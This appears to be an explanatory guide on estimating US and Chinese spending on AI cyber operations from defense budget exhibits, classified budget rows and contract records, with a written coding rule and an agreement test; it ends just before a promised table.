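# Reading defense budgets and procurement records for hidden spending on AI cyber operations

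## What budgets and contract records reveal about secret cyber programs

AI cyber operations are military or intelligence activities that use artificial intelligence to spy on or attack foreign computer networks, or to defend a network against others. Neither the United States nor China publishes a total for what it spends on them, so analysts have to estimate the spending from budget requests, contract awards and calls for bids, which officials wrote for other purposes.

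The closest public total in the United States is the Pentagon's request of about $15.1 billion for all cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026), which is much too broad to show spending on AI cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) divides this into $9.1 billion for cybersecurity, $5.4 billion for cyberspace operations and $611.9 million for research and development. The total includes secret programs, but the breakdown has no figure for AI, and some AI programs in the cyber budget do not have "cyber" in their names.

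### Four kinds of record

US defense agencies publish budget justification books every year to persuade Congress to fund them, and so they explain their requests program by program. The Pentagon's comptroller collects the research requests in a single list, the R-1, and sends it to the oversight committees along with the president's budget. The unit of this list is the program element, a numbered block of research money. In the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), for example, program element 0305251A covers the Army's cyberspace operations forces, with a request of $22.9 million for 2027. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

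The second record is the secret US intelligence budget for 2013, known as the "black budget", which the agencies wrote only for Congress. Edward Snowden leaked it, and the *Washington Post* published a small part of it.

US contract databases exist because federal law requires agencies to report what they buy and from whom. Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, post tenders because they need companies to bid. What officials write in a record depends on who will read it. Officials asking Congress for money describe purposes at length, while a purchasing office that wants usable bids describes the product and may never mention what it is for.

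### One dollar from request to payment

Suppose that Cyber Command, the US military command for operations in networks, wants one dollar in fiscal 2026 for AI software to find weaknesses in computer systems. This request would go through the same steps as a real one.

Funding for a cyber program starts as a request to Congress. If the program is public, the request appears in Cyber Command's justification book and again in the R-1, inside a program element. If the program is secret, the explanation goes to Congress in a classified annex that only cleared readers may open. The 2013 black budget was also a formal request to Congress, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013).

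The next step is the yearly defense authorization act, which permits the program and usually names an amount. The act normally does not grant that money, though newspapers often report that it does. According to a plain-language guide from the Congressional Budget Office, the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated" leaves the funding to a later law.

That later law is the appropriation act, which gives the agency budget authority, the legal power to commit the money. This money is discretionary. For mandatory money, the authorizing law itself provides the funds. Defense has traditionally received little mandatory money, but the 2025 reconciliation act (Public Law 119-21) gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion of it, and the R-1 now lists the two kinds in separate columns. An analyst who reads only the discretionary column will miss part of the funding for some programs.

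After Congress appropriates the money, the Pentagon records the enacted amounts in a baseline document, the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). The 2026 act became law on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year it funds. The department can still move money after that. Under the rules in the explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, it needs advance approval only when transfers into or out of a research line exceed $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. An ordinary $50 million line could therefore lose or gain $10 million without a new vote or a prior request. That is a large margin for small programs, and the visible AI programs tend to be small.

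The dollar becomes an obligation when Cyber Command signs a contract, which legally binds the government to pay. It can then appear in a contract database. The same entry may show a ceiling, the most the contract could ever pay, which might be ten dollars even though the command has committed only one. Money that an agency doesn't obligate in time, typically within one to several years, expires.

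Payment, which budget officials call an outlay, comes last, sometimes years later. Contract databases mainly track obligations, so outlays are the hardest step to follow for any single program.

Chinese records cover fewer stages of the spending process. A tender shows that a unit intends to buy something. An award notice names the winner and sometimes the price, and corresponds roughly to an obligation. China publishes no program-by-program budget request that an analyst could compare with these records.

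Adding figures from different budget stages counts the same money more than once, because the request, the appropriation and the obligation are records of the same money at three dates. For example, the Pentagon requested $33.6 billion for 2026 for the Military Intelligence Program, one of the two accounts of US intelligence spending, and the appropriated figure was $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Their sum, $64.5 billion, is meaningless, but the difference is a valid measure of how far the appropriation fell short of the request, which was $2.7 billion.

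Comparing stages of spending can mislead if it ignores the delay between them. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the act. A contract search then could have found at most about $78 billion of the $156.2 billion, and an analyst might have mistaken the other half for secret spending when officials had not committed it yet. Congress had also not yet funded the Pentagon for 2027 when Daniels (2026) laid out the possible outcomes in *FY 2027 Defense Funding* on October 28, so the 2027 figures below are requests.

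### Where the secret money sits

Classified annexes appear at several stages of the budget process. The Pentagon sends one with its request, and the appropriators write another that contains all their changes to secret programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also has one. Congress can therefore cut or enlarge individual secret cyber programs, as it can public ones, while outsiders learn at most that the annexes exist.

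Some of this money appears publicly in the R-1, in rows titled "Classified Programs". Each row has the dummy number 999999999 in place of a program element number and gives one sum for an unstated number of secret efforts. Across the department, these rows total $35.3 billion for 2025, $37.2 billion for 2026 and $58.7 billion in the 2027 request, about a sixth of all the research money requested for that year.

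The R-1 repeats these rows for each military service and each stage of research, so an analyst can tell who holds the secret money and how close the work is to use. The Army's secret request for 2027 is $511.5 million, less than 1 percent of the total, so nearly all the money is for the other services and the defense agencies. The Army's request includes $32.9 million for applied research and $261.5 million for advanced components and prototypes. But the rows do not show whether the money is for a hacking tool, an aircraft or a satellite.

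The two intelligence accounts are wider and span departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgeting says the National Intelligence Program serves policymakers and the Military Intelligence Program serves forces in the field. The Director of National Intelligence manages the national account, which pays for all of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and for strategic intelligence work in other departments, including work by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's agency for intercepting communications. An under secretary at the Pentagon manages the military account.

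A program is meant to be national if it supports more than one department, and military if it meets a need that only the Pentagon has, but in practice the categories overlap. The military account can also pay to improve national systems, and some programs draw on both accounts. DeVine (2018), in *Intelligence Community Spending*, counted six intelligence organizations with money from both. An AI tool for one of these organizations could be funded from either account or split between them.

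The government publishes only the totals for its national and military intelligence programs. The national program received $73.3 billion for 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request for 2026 was $81.9 billion, and ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the same figure for 2027. The military request rose by almost half in one year, from $33.6 billion to the $50.0 billion listed in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The department's short announcement doesn't attribute the increase to any particular activity, so cyber operations may account for much of it or none.

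These hiding places overlap. The NSA is a Pentagon agency that draws on the intelligence accounts, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the organizations that share the request for cyberspace operations. One secret NSA research project could therefore be counted in a Classified Programs row, an intelligence total and the $15.1 billion cyber request. Adding those figures together would count the project three times, an error similar to adding stages but harder to notice.

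Analysts instead subtract every visible line from a published total and call the remainder a residual. Cyber Command's part of the 2026 cyber request was about $2.6 billion, including $314 million for its headquarters and $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out its operations. That leaves a residual of roughly $1 billion. It would be wrong to call that $1 billion secret, because some of it is probably public spending, such as the $62.5 million for sensors and related equipment in the command's procurement request. Each further line that an analyst finds makes the residual smaller, so the residual is an upper limit on the hidden money within that total, and often well above the actual amount.

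### Attack, defense and espionage

An analyst who has found a program and its cost still has to work out what the program is for. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on cyberspace operations gives the Pentagon's categories. Offensive operations project power "by the application of force in and through cyberspace". Defensive operations protect the Pentagon's networks and friendly ones, and may take place inside or outside the Pentagon's own networks. Another category covers the routine work of designing, building and running the Pentagon's networks.

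Espionage is missing from this list. The Pentagon treats it as intelligence activity conducted in cyberspace, and much of its funding comes from the intelligence accounts. An analyst who searches only for "offensive" and "defensive" programs will tend to miss espionage.

The definitions are getting old. The last public version of the US doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018). The military revised it in December 2022, but the new text, though unclassified, is available only to people with a Pentagon access card, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023).

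A bigger difficulty is that one tool can serve all three purposes. The invented software finds weaknesses in computer systems. A defender runs it on a friendly network and repairs whatever turns up. A spy uses the same weakness to enter a foreign network and copy files quietly, and an attacker uses it to shut the network down. The same code can find the flaw in each case, but the orders for using it differ. The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*, a guidebook extract for military readers, explains that missions in foreign cyberspace need their own authority, and that both offensive missions and defensive responses may involve secret collection or open attack. The orders for these missions come long after the purchase and do not appear in budgets or contracts.

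The buyer's name seldom shows what a purchase is for either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command explains that the command defends the Pentagon's systems and also supports commanders with cyber operations. The command's AI plans include an area called "vulnerabilities and exploits", which would suit a defender, a spy or an attacker. When the purpose is deliberately left out of a record, it is most accurate to list it as "unknown".

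### Why some figures are public

The budget overview in congressional auditor GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) traces Congress's power over public money to Article I of the Constitution. That article also requires the government to publish an account of its spending "from time to time", but sets no required level of detail. Legislators and agencies have argued over how detailed the account should be since the first large secret programs.

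The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended publishing the overall intelligence budget and the budgets of the individual agencies. In 2007, Congress adopted only the first part of that recommendation. ODNI must disclose the total appropriated for the national intelligence program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, and since February 2011 it has also published the amount requested. No statute requires disclosure of the military intelligence total. The Pentagon releases it voluntarily, saying that one overall figure "does not jeopardize any classified activities", but withholds all more detailed figures.

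The security case for withholding the rest is that an intended target could learn what to guard against from a new budget line for one kind of intrusion that grows from year to year. The case is weaker for agency totals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Arlen Specter, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the head of the CIA in 1996 that nobody had properly explained the reasons for budget secrecy and that he did not see that they existed. But when the *Washington Post* obtained the 2013 budget, its editors withheld about 90 percent of it because sensitive details appeared throughout the text. Program descriptions are evidently more sensitive than agency totals, and an estimate of AI spending requires those descriptions.

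### The order of work

An analyst first has to decide what counts as AI spending for cyber operations, since every later figure depends on that choice. The next step is to read the US justification books line by line, because they are the most detailed public source. It makes sense to estimate what the classified accounts contain only after exhausting those books, and the leaked 2013 budget gives a rare look at how such accounts are divided. Contract databases then show what US agencies went on to buy. For China, the analyst finds and codes military tenders, then examines what they show about AI and cyber operations. National totals for China and Russia provide a rough upper limit where more detailed records are missing. Finally, the analyst works out whether secrecy has made each figure too high or too low, reports a range, and states what budgets and contracts cannot establish.

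## Deciding what counts as AI spending for cyber operations

The Department of War's R-1, a public list of research budget lines, includes three Army lines for 2026 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, ten with "cyber", and none with both. An analyst who counts only titles with both terms will report that the Army spends nothing on AI cyber research, while one who counts all thirteen lines will report $258.5 million. The difference comes from how they choose which lines to count, not from secrecy, since both use the same public list.

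The Army also has $498.2 million for secret research of all kinds in 2026. Secrecy would affect the estimate as much as the choice between these two ways of counting only if more than half of that money were for AI cyber operations.

### Counting by title, by description or by share

The title rule counts a line only if its title has both an AI term and a cyber term. No Navy line qualifies. The count is reproducible but nearly useless.

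Titles are a poor guide even to AI spending alone. The Army's three AI lines have $68.2 million in 2026 and nothing in the 2027 request. The Army may have stopped the work or moved it under other titles, and the R-1 doesn't show which. Some titles name an office instead of an activity, such as the main development line of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $11.2 million in the 2027 request. Over the same period, "Alpha-1 Development Activities" grew from $48.5 million to $1.5 billion. A keyword search would miss that growth, so AI work would appear to have collapsed. A search for the letters "AI" would also pick up "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)", a $668.6 million request with no sign of artificial intelligence in its title.

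The description rule counts a line if its explanation in the justification book mentions both AI and cyber work. This finds AI in programs whose titles don't mention it, but requires much more reading. The rule mainly overcounts, because one sentence about machine learning can bring in the whole cost of a large program. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), its summary of the 2027 budget, describes a plan to make the department an "AI-first" organization, so a program manager who wants money may well relabel older statistical software as AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of Cyber Command's six areas for AI is "modeling and predictive analytics", which could cover a modern neural network or a decades-old forecasting method.

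The description rule also misses AI added to ordinary software. If a command renews its license for a security product and the vendor has added a language model, the budget text may still describe a software license. Much of this money is outside the research budget. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands buy most of their working software with operation and maintenance money, the account that also pays for training and repairs. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to these commands and would gain from more funding, but the R-1 supports the point about accounts. Its separate category for software pilot programs is $2.0 billion of a $343.7 billion request for 2027, or about 0.6 percent. An analyst who reads only research lines will therefore undercount AI tools already in use.

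The share rule multiplies all cyber spending by an assumed AI share. For the Army's ten cyber lines in 2026, which total $190.3 million, a 10 percent share gives $19 million and a 50 percent share gives $95 million. This rule can count AI spending that nobody labeled as AI. But the Pentagon publishes no such share, so the analyst's guess determines the result. The rule also applies the same share to every cyber dollar, including money for salaries, training courses and encryption equipment.

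### What the Pentagon's cyber total contains

Analysts are most tempted to apply the share rule to the Pentagon's total for "cyberspace activities". The table compares the 2026 request, from that year's Department of Defense *Overview*, with the 2027 request.

| Part of the request | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
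| Research and development | $611.9 million | $633 million | +3% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

Cybersecurity is the largest part and mostly pays for protecting the Pentagon's own systems. It includes new encryption equipment, checks on suppliers, help for defense contractors and the move to "zero trust", a design that assumes intruders are already inside the network. Cyberspace operations covers attack, active defense, intelligence, training and "Hunt Forward" missions, in which US teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks. About $4.1 billion of the 2027 operations money is for Cyber Command. The research money pays for prototypes, some of which use AI.

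The share rule has one advantage over the other two because the totals it uses already include secret programs. The uncertainty is in which share to use. For 2027, the estimate for AI cyber operations is $1.0 billion with a 5 percent share and $6.2 billion with a 30 percent share. An analyst must also decide whether to include routine cybersecurity in the total. Ten percent of everything is about $2.1 billion, but 10 percent of operations and research alone is about $0.8 billion.

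The total grew by a third, which could reflect higher spending or a change in what the Pentagon counts. The 2026 and 2027 overviews use the same three parts and describe them in much the same words. They also list nearly the same uses of AI, including automated defense, AI-assisted searches for intruders and AI to "increase scale of cyber effects operations". Among the cybersecurity examples, the 2027 text drops identity and access management and adds the teams that monitor networks for threats. Neither overview announces a new definition. The different examples might reflect new priorities or just a new draft, and they are not enough evidence to call the growth an accounting change.

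There is better evidence that the totals shift for other reasons. GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, gives a 2026 cyber request of $14.3 billion, $0.8 billion less than the overview. GovWin took its figure from a separate Pentagon technology budget that leaves out money from the reconciliation act. Its cybersecurity figure is also $0.8 billion lower, at $8.3 billion, while its operations figure is the same, so the reconciliation money for cyber was probably all in cybersecurity. Comparing the overview's 2027 figure with GovWin's 2026 figure, instead of the overview's own, raises the apparent growth from 36 percent to 43 percent.

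The Pentagon also revises its spending figures for past years. It first put cyber spending for 2024 at $14.4 billion, then lowered the figure by just over $1 billion, which is more than its cyber research request for 2027. Most of the reduction was in cyberspace operations, and GovWin could find no explanation for it.

MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*, an early account of the 2027 budget, put the request for "cyber-related activities" at $11.3 billion. MeriTalk reported the $20.5 billion total later, when Pentagon officials testified to a House subcommittee. It didn't explain the difference, but the smaller figure may leave out some accounts or kinds of money. An analyst comparing two years should take both figures from the same series of documents and record each document's title and date.

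### What the official AI total contains

The Pentagon's headline figure for AI in 2027 is $58.5 billion, nearly three times the cyber total, but the department describes that sum in two ways in the same budget overview. In the summary, the Department of War describes it as an investment in AI and in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. In a later chapter, it describes the sum only as "investment in AI".

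Most of the requested AI money, $46.0 billion, is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centers, with rented commercial capacity for busy periods. Another $6.8 billion would build AI into military and business systems, $2.3 billion would go to two command-and-control systems, and $2.2 billion would go to AI research. The summary does not itemize the remaining amount, roughly $1.2 billion.

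None of these parts has a figure for cyber operations, though several could include spending on them. The AI Arsenal is the hardest to divide, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would share it. If cyber units used 1 percent of it, their share would be $460 million, almost three-quarters of the Pentagon's cyber research request. Leaving out shared computing may therefore miss a large part of the real cost, but if all of it is counted, most of the total will be spending on data centers.

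An analyst should not add the AI and cyber totals together, since a program that uses machine learning to search for intruders could fall under both.

The $46.0 billion is mandatory funding that depends on a new reconciliation act, and Lackey reported in July 2026 that senior Republican appropriators had "poured cold water" on the plan. Without that money, the AI request would fall by 79 percent to $12.5 billion. That drop would not reflect any change in how much AI the Pentagon's hackers use.

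### How a drone program can swamp the count

One line in the R-1 can badly distort an estimate of AI spending. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has $225.9 million in 2026 and a request of $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. An analyst who treats "autonomous" as an AI keyword will count the full request, which would almost double the official AI total.

All but $1.0 billion of the request for this line is mandatory money, and that mandatory part matches the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon lists, separately from AI, for its "Drone Dominance" program. The program consists of $16.9 billion for drones and other unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion for defenses against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for an environment in which autonomous systems can work together, and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions. Some drones use AI, but most of the money appears to be for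 equipment and supply, and none of the published parts is for operations in computer networks.

Even a description rule can fail here. The department describes the logistics money as paying for a "logistics network" that can sustain "autonomous operations". A computer search that accepted "autonomous" as an AI term and "network" as a cyber term would count the whole $54.6 billion line as AI cyber spending. That is more than two and a half times everything the Pentagon requested for cyberspace activities. It would add almost as much to an estimate as assuming that all $58.7 billion of secret research in the R-1's Classified Programs rows was for AI cyber operations.

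Officials sometimes combine categories in a single figure. The White House's emergency budget request to Congress in June 2026 included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", and Lackey found no detail on what it would buy. An analyst has no sound way to divide that sum between the two categories and should list it separately.

### A written coding rule

A useful rule must lead two people working independently to classify the same page the same way. The version below builds on the description rule and requires a stated link between the AI and the cyber work.

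1. Use the smallest item in a justification book that has its own description and its own dollar amount. Use a whole program element only if the agency gives nothing smaller.
2. Look for a definite AI term: artificial intelligence, machine learning, AI/ML, deep learning, neural network, language model or generative AI. If the text has only "autonomy", "automation", "predictive analytics" or "decision support", read the item closely, but do not include it on the strength of those words.
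3. Look for a cyber task, such as finding or exploiting software flaws, gaining access to a foreign network, detecting intruders or defending a network. The word "network" is not enough.
4. Include the item only if the text connects the two, so that AI performs or assists the cyber task.
5. Record a low and a high amount. If the whole item is AI cyber work, both are the full amount. If AI cyber work is one part of the item, the low amount is whatever the agency states for that part, or zero if it states nothing, and the high amount is the full item.
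6. Put staff pay and shared computing in separate columns. Add them to the total only where the agency assigns an amount to AI cyber work.
7. Record the purpose as espionage, attack, defense or unknown. Record the fiscal year, the budget stage and whether the money is discretionary or mandatory.
8. Copy the sentence that decided the case, with its page number.

The fourth step excludes some work that the Pentagon classifies as AI. The Pentagon's list of AI work in cyberspace operations includes checking AI systems for weaknesses and defending against an enemy's use of AI, but a team can do both without using AI. Under this rule, the work counts only if the team uses AI to do it. A separate column for "security of AI systems" lets readers add the rest back.

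The Army's largest cyber line, "Defensive CYBER - Software Prototype Development", has a 2027 request of $94.1 million. If its description mentions machine learning for detecting intruders as one of several projects, without a separate price, the coder enters a low amount of zero and a high amount of $94.1 million. Finding a price for the project would narrow that range. If the description has no AI term, the coder leaves the line out. The drone line fails at the third step because its published parts contain no cyber task.

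The rule will miss AI that officials did not mention, and it cannot classify secret programs. An analyst can still use the share rule for those, but should report the result as a separate estimate and state the assumed share. Adding it to the coded lines without a label would hide which dollars came from documents and which came from an assumption.

### Testing whether two coders agree

To test the rule, two people independently code the same sample of items. The sample should include plenty of borderline cases, because nearly everyone will agree to exclude obvious items such as a tank engine. When most items are that obvious, the plain percentage of agreement is misleading, because even two careless coders can agree on nearly all of them.

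Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two coders read 200 items. Both include 12 and both exclude 178. The first coder alone includes another 6, and the second alone includes another 4. They agree on 190 items, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.95. The first coder included 9 percent of the items and the second 8 percent, so by chance they would both include 0.7 percent and both exclude 83.7 percent, which makes *p*<sub>e</sub> about 0.844. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.68. Researchers often want 0.8 or more before they rely on a coding, so 95 percent agreement would not be good enough here. The coders should discuss the ten disputed items, rewrite whichever step caused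 the disagreements and test the new wording on a fresh sample.

Kappa weights every item equally, regardless of cost. Two coders could agree on 199 of 200 items and still differ by $54.6 billion if the item they disagreed on were the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They should also compare their dollar totals, and both should read the most expensive items in full before settling on a figure.

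## Reading the US budget justification books line by line

The coding rule requires analysts to use the smallest part of a budget that has its own description and cost. In the Pentagon's research budget, that is usually a project or a single effort within one. Analysts find it by working down through a series of standard forms called exhibits.

Cyber Command's "AI for Cyber Operations" project is good practice because its title alone meets the test for AI and cyber work. The command requested $5 million for it for 2026 and $138 million for 2027. The percentage in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* is correct for those two figures. But a separate law had already given the command another $250 million for AI, and if most of that money is for 2026, the command's AI funding will fall in 2027.

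### From the R-1 down to a project

| Exhibit | What it covers | What an analyst gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Every research program element | Amounts for last year, this year and the requested year, by kind of money |
| R-2 | One program element | The cost of each project, plans for later years, changes since the last request |
| R-2A | One project | Descriptions of the planned work, with prices for the main efforts |
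| R-3 | The costs of one project | Contractors, contract types, award dates |
| P-40 | One procurement line | Equipment, software and licenses to buy |
| OP-5 | Operation and maintenance | Staff, services and running costs, with reasons for changes |

The search starts in the R-1, the Department of War's list of program elements. Cyber Command's all end in JCY, so searching the 2027 list for those letters finds every one. The AI project belongs to 0306250JCY, "Cyber Operations Technology Support". The first two digits of a program element give a broad category, such as 02 for general purpose forces and 03 for intelligence and communications. They don't show whether the money is for espionage, since 0306250JCY also funds the command's cyber weapons.

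The program element number is a more reliable search term than the line number printed beside it, which changes as the Pentagon adds and drops other programs. The main row for 0306250JCY was line 270 in the 2025 request and line 293 in the 2027 request.

The same program element number can also appear in several rows. In U.S. Cyber Command's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024), 0306250JCY appears three times because the command divided the work by stage of development. It requested $52.7 million for prototypes, $479.7 million for systems close to use or already in use, and $85.2 million for software pilot programs. An analyst who found only the largest row would have missed $137.9 million, or 22 percent of the $617.6 million total.

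The units also differ between documents. The R-1 lists amounts in thousands of dollars, so "1,303,094" means about $1.3 billion. The R-2 and R-2A use millions, and laws usually use whole dollars.

The R-2 exhibit opens with a cost table that has one row per project and columns for past years, the requested year and, normally, the four years after it. A description of the program's mission follows the table, then a "program change summary", which compares the new request with the amount planned for the same year in the previous year's budget. The summary has separate rows for cuts by Congress, additions by Congress, transfers and other adjustments, so an analyst can often tell who changed a figure even without a stated reason.

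Each project then has its own R-2A. Most of the reading is here, because the R-2A describes what the agency did last year and what it plans to do next, often in bullet points under an effort with its own price. Titles at this level can be very bland. For example, the 2025 book has an effort called "HQ Engineering and Analytic Support" whose description includes a targeting strategy that would help the command "identify potential cyber targets".

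The R-3 breaks a project's cost into categories such as development, testing and management. For each, it lists the contractor or government laboratory, its location, the type of contract and the award date. An analyst can search for these details in a contract database. Agencies often write "various" or "to be determined" instead of a name, especially for work that has not started, so a new AI project's R-3 may contain almost nothing useful.

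### The other two accounts

The research book covers only part of Cyber Command's funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the command also requests funds for procurement and for operation and maintenance, and the Pentagon explains those requests in separate books.

The procurement form is the P-40. U.S. Cyber Command's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2025) is 15 pages long and covers a line called CY01, "Cyberspace Operations". HigherGov, a commercial site that copies and summarizes budget documents, has a page on the research element, *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, and another on CY01, which lists the 2026 procurement request as $73.4 million. CY01 pays for hardware, software and licenses, so an AI product that the command buys ready-made could appear here instead of in the research book. The quantity row, which on a missile's P-40 gives the number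 of missiles, is blank for CY01, so an analyst cannot calculate a unit cost.

The operation and maintenance account is larger and harder to use. Cyber Command's resources for 2026 came to about $2.6 billion, and its research request was about $1.3 billion. If the $2.6 billion includes all of that research, roughly $1.2 billion remains after procurement, and most of it is probably operation and maintenance. The OP-5 exhibit groups this money by broad activity and explains increases, decreases and transfers from one year to the next, but it seldom gives the price of a single piece of software.

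DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget* explains that the command created the AI project by moving funds from operation and maintenance to research between 2025 and 2026. Breaking Defense calls the $5 million the command's "first dedicated spend on AI". It was the first with its own project title, but the command had set up an AI task force in 2024, and that task force already had funding. An analyst who reads only the research book will therefore see AI spending jump from zero to $5 million, even though some or all of the increase is money moved from another account.

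An analyst can catch such a transfer by comparing both books for the same two years. If research funding rises by $5 million and the OP-5 lists a matching transfer out, the total has not changed. An analyst who has only the research book should record the $5 million as the amount labeled AI in 2026 and leave open how much of it is new.

### Renamed projects and plans for later years

Project codes also change. For 2025, Cyber Command replaced nearly all of its codes and printed a table of old and new ones at the front of the book. "Cyber Weapons/Tools" changed from CY06 to CY50W1. A separate code, CY50W2, covers tools for "hard targets". In the new codes, the two digits after "CY" match the last two digits of the program element number. The AI project's code is CY50H1, so a reader can tell that it belongs to 0306250JCY even if a page shows only the project code.

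The budget for "CYBERCOM Activities", which supports the command's headquarters, fell 45 percent, from $65.5 million in 2024 under its old code, CY04, to $35.7 million in 2025 under its new code, CY59A1. The old code has nothing after 2024 and the new code has nothing for 2024, so an analyst who missed the change of code would report that the command had canceled the work or started a new program, depending on which code they followed.

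The same program element shows how much plans for later years can change. The previous budget had planned $65.9 million for 2025, but the command requested only $35.7 million, 46 percent less. The program change summary lists the whole difference as "Budget Year Realignment", which gives the type of change but not the reason. The 2025 book then planned $34.4 million for 2026 and $34.8 million for 2027. The 2027 R-1 has $30.2 million and $31.7 million for those years, which is $4.2 million and $3.1 million less than planned.

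These errors are small compared with the first one. But one program element is too small a sample to estimate a general error rate from, and headquarters support is probably more predictable than AI.

For the AI project, Breaking Defense reports plans of $124 million for 2028, $50 million for 2029 and $47 million for 2030. If the command follows these plans, the project's budget will fall by two-thirds within three years. The command might expect to finish setting up the software and then pay to run it from operation and maintenance funds, as often happens when development ends. The lower figures might also be placeholders that officials will raise next year. The figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and an analyst should label them as plans and exclude them from any total for requests.

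HigherGov notes on its page for the program element that the Pentagon left line-by-line forecasts out of its 2026 request. Readers outside the government therefore can't tell from the 2026 book whether the command already expected to ask for $138 million a year later.

### What the AI project buys

The project grew out of the defense authorization act for 2023, in which Congress required a five-year plan for adopting AI in the cyber forces. Cyber Command placed its AI task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force, one of its elite units. The $5 million requested for 2026 was for trials. According to DefenseScoop, the unit would test AI tools in 90-day cycles so that it could quickly drop the ones that failed. The project would also set standards for the command's data and label the data already collected, since AI systems need consistent data to learn from. According to HigherGov's summary,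 the command could buy the tools through ordinary competitive contracts or through "other transaction agreements," which fall outside the normal procurement rules.

The 2027 request would turn those trials into a program for the whole command. It would create more AI task forces, give staff access to large language models at several levels of classification, and add AI to the training of cyber teams. Breaking Defense quotes budget text that describes improvements in four areas.

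The first use listed is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where AI would process large datasets, track adversaries' activity and support reconnaissance missions. For offense, AI would help choose and study targets, plan operations automatically and identify the systems a mission depends on, so that the command could carry out more operations in less time. The defensive work includes faster analysis of malware found on partners' networks, automated use of intelligence and standard reports.

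The last area is "integrated foundational activities", meaning the shared systems that the other three need. It covers training models, checking that they are reliable, running them in the cloud and teaching technical staff. It also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, and software for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

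Breaking Defense gives no separate amount for any of the four areas, and nothing in the text supports an even split of $34.5 million each. The descriptions also overlap, since the intelligence work is meant to serve "both offensive and defensive missions" and the shared systems serve all the work. A breakdown by area would narrow the estimate, but part of the money would still have more than one purpose.

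Under the coding rule, the whole project counts as AI cyber work, so the low and high amounts for 2027 are both $138 million. According to the text, some of the money is for offense, some for defense and some for intelligence, so each gets more than zero and less than $138 million. The most precise entry the evidence allows for purpose is "mixed, no split published." Even so, more is public about this project than about most secret programs, because the command openly states that it wants AI for attacks.

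The reconnaissance work also needs care because it could be ordinary espionage or preparation for a military operation. The command calls it "intelligence", and the spreadsheet should keep that word.

### AI outside the AI project

The $138 million is a minimum for the command's use of AI, because other projects in 0306250JCY also fund some of it. HigherGov's summary of the 2026 request includes "Data and Analytics" (CY50D2), which looks for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks and tests AI-based services for detecting threats. This project meets the rule's test for a link between AI and a cyber task, but its low amount is zero unless the book lists a separate amount for the AI tests.

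The cyber weapons projects are less clear. They fund "payloads, exploits, implants", meaning the code that breaks into a system, keeps access to it and does the damage. According to the summary, the projects aim to automate operations that rely on intelligence, but "automate" isn't one of the rule's definite AI terms, so the coder leaves them out unless the full R-2A is more specific. This exclusion could be large, because outside researchers and companies were using language models to find software flaws in 2026, and a unit that develops exploits very likely was too.

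Another project, "Data and Sensors" (CY50S1), pays for sensors on networks in Guam and elsewhere and for better "automated alerting". That phrase might refer to machine learning or to simple matching against a list of known threats, so it gets the same treatment.

HigherGov's descriptions are summaries, and a summary can add or drop an AI term. The coder should use them only to decide which pages of the justification book to open.

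The program element as a whole has a 2027 request of $1.3 billion. The AI project accounts for 10.6 percent of that.

### Why the command's budget did not double

The same R-1 can show Cyber Command's research budget doubling or barely growing, depending on which 2026 column an analyst uses. The table lists the command's program elements in millions of dollars.

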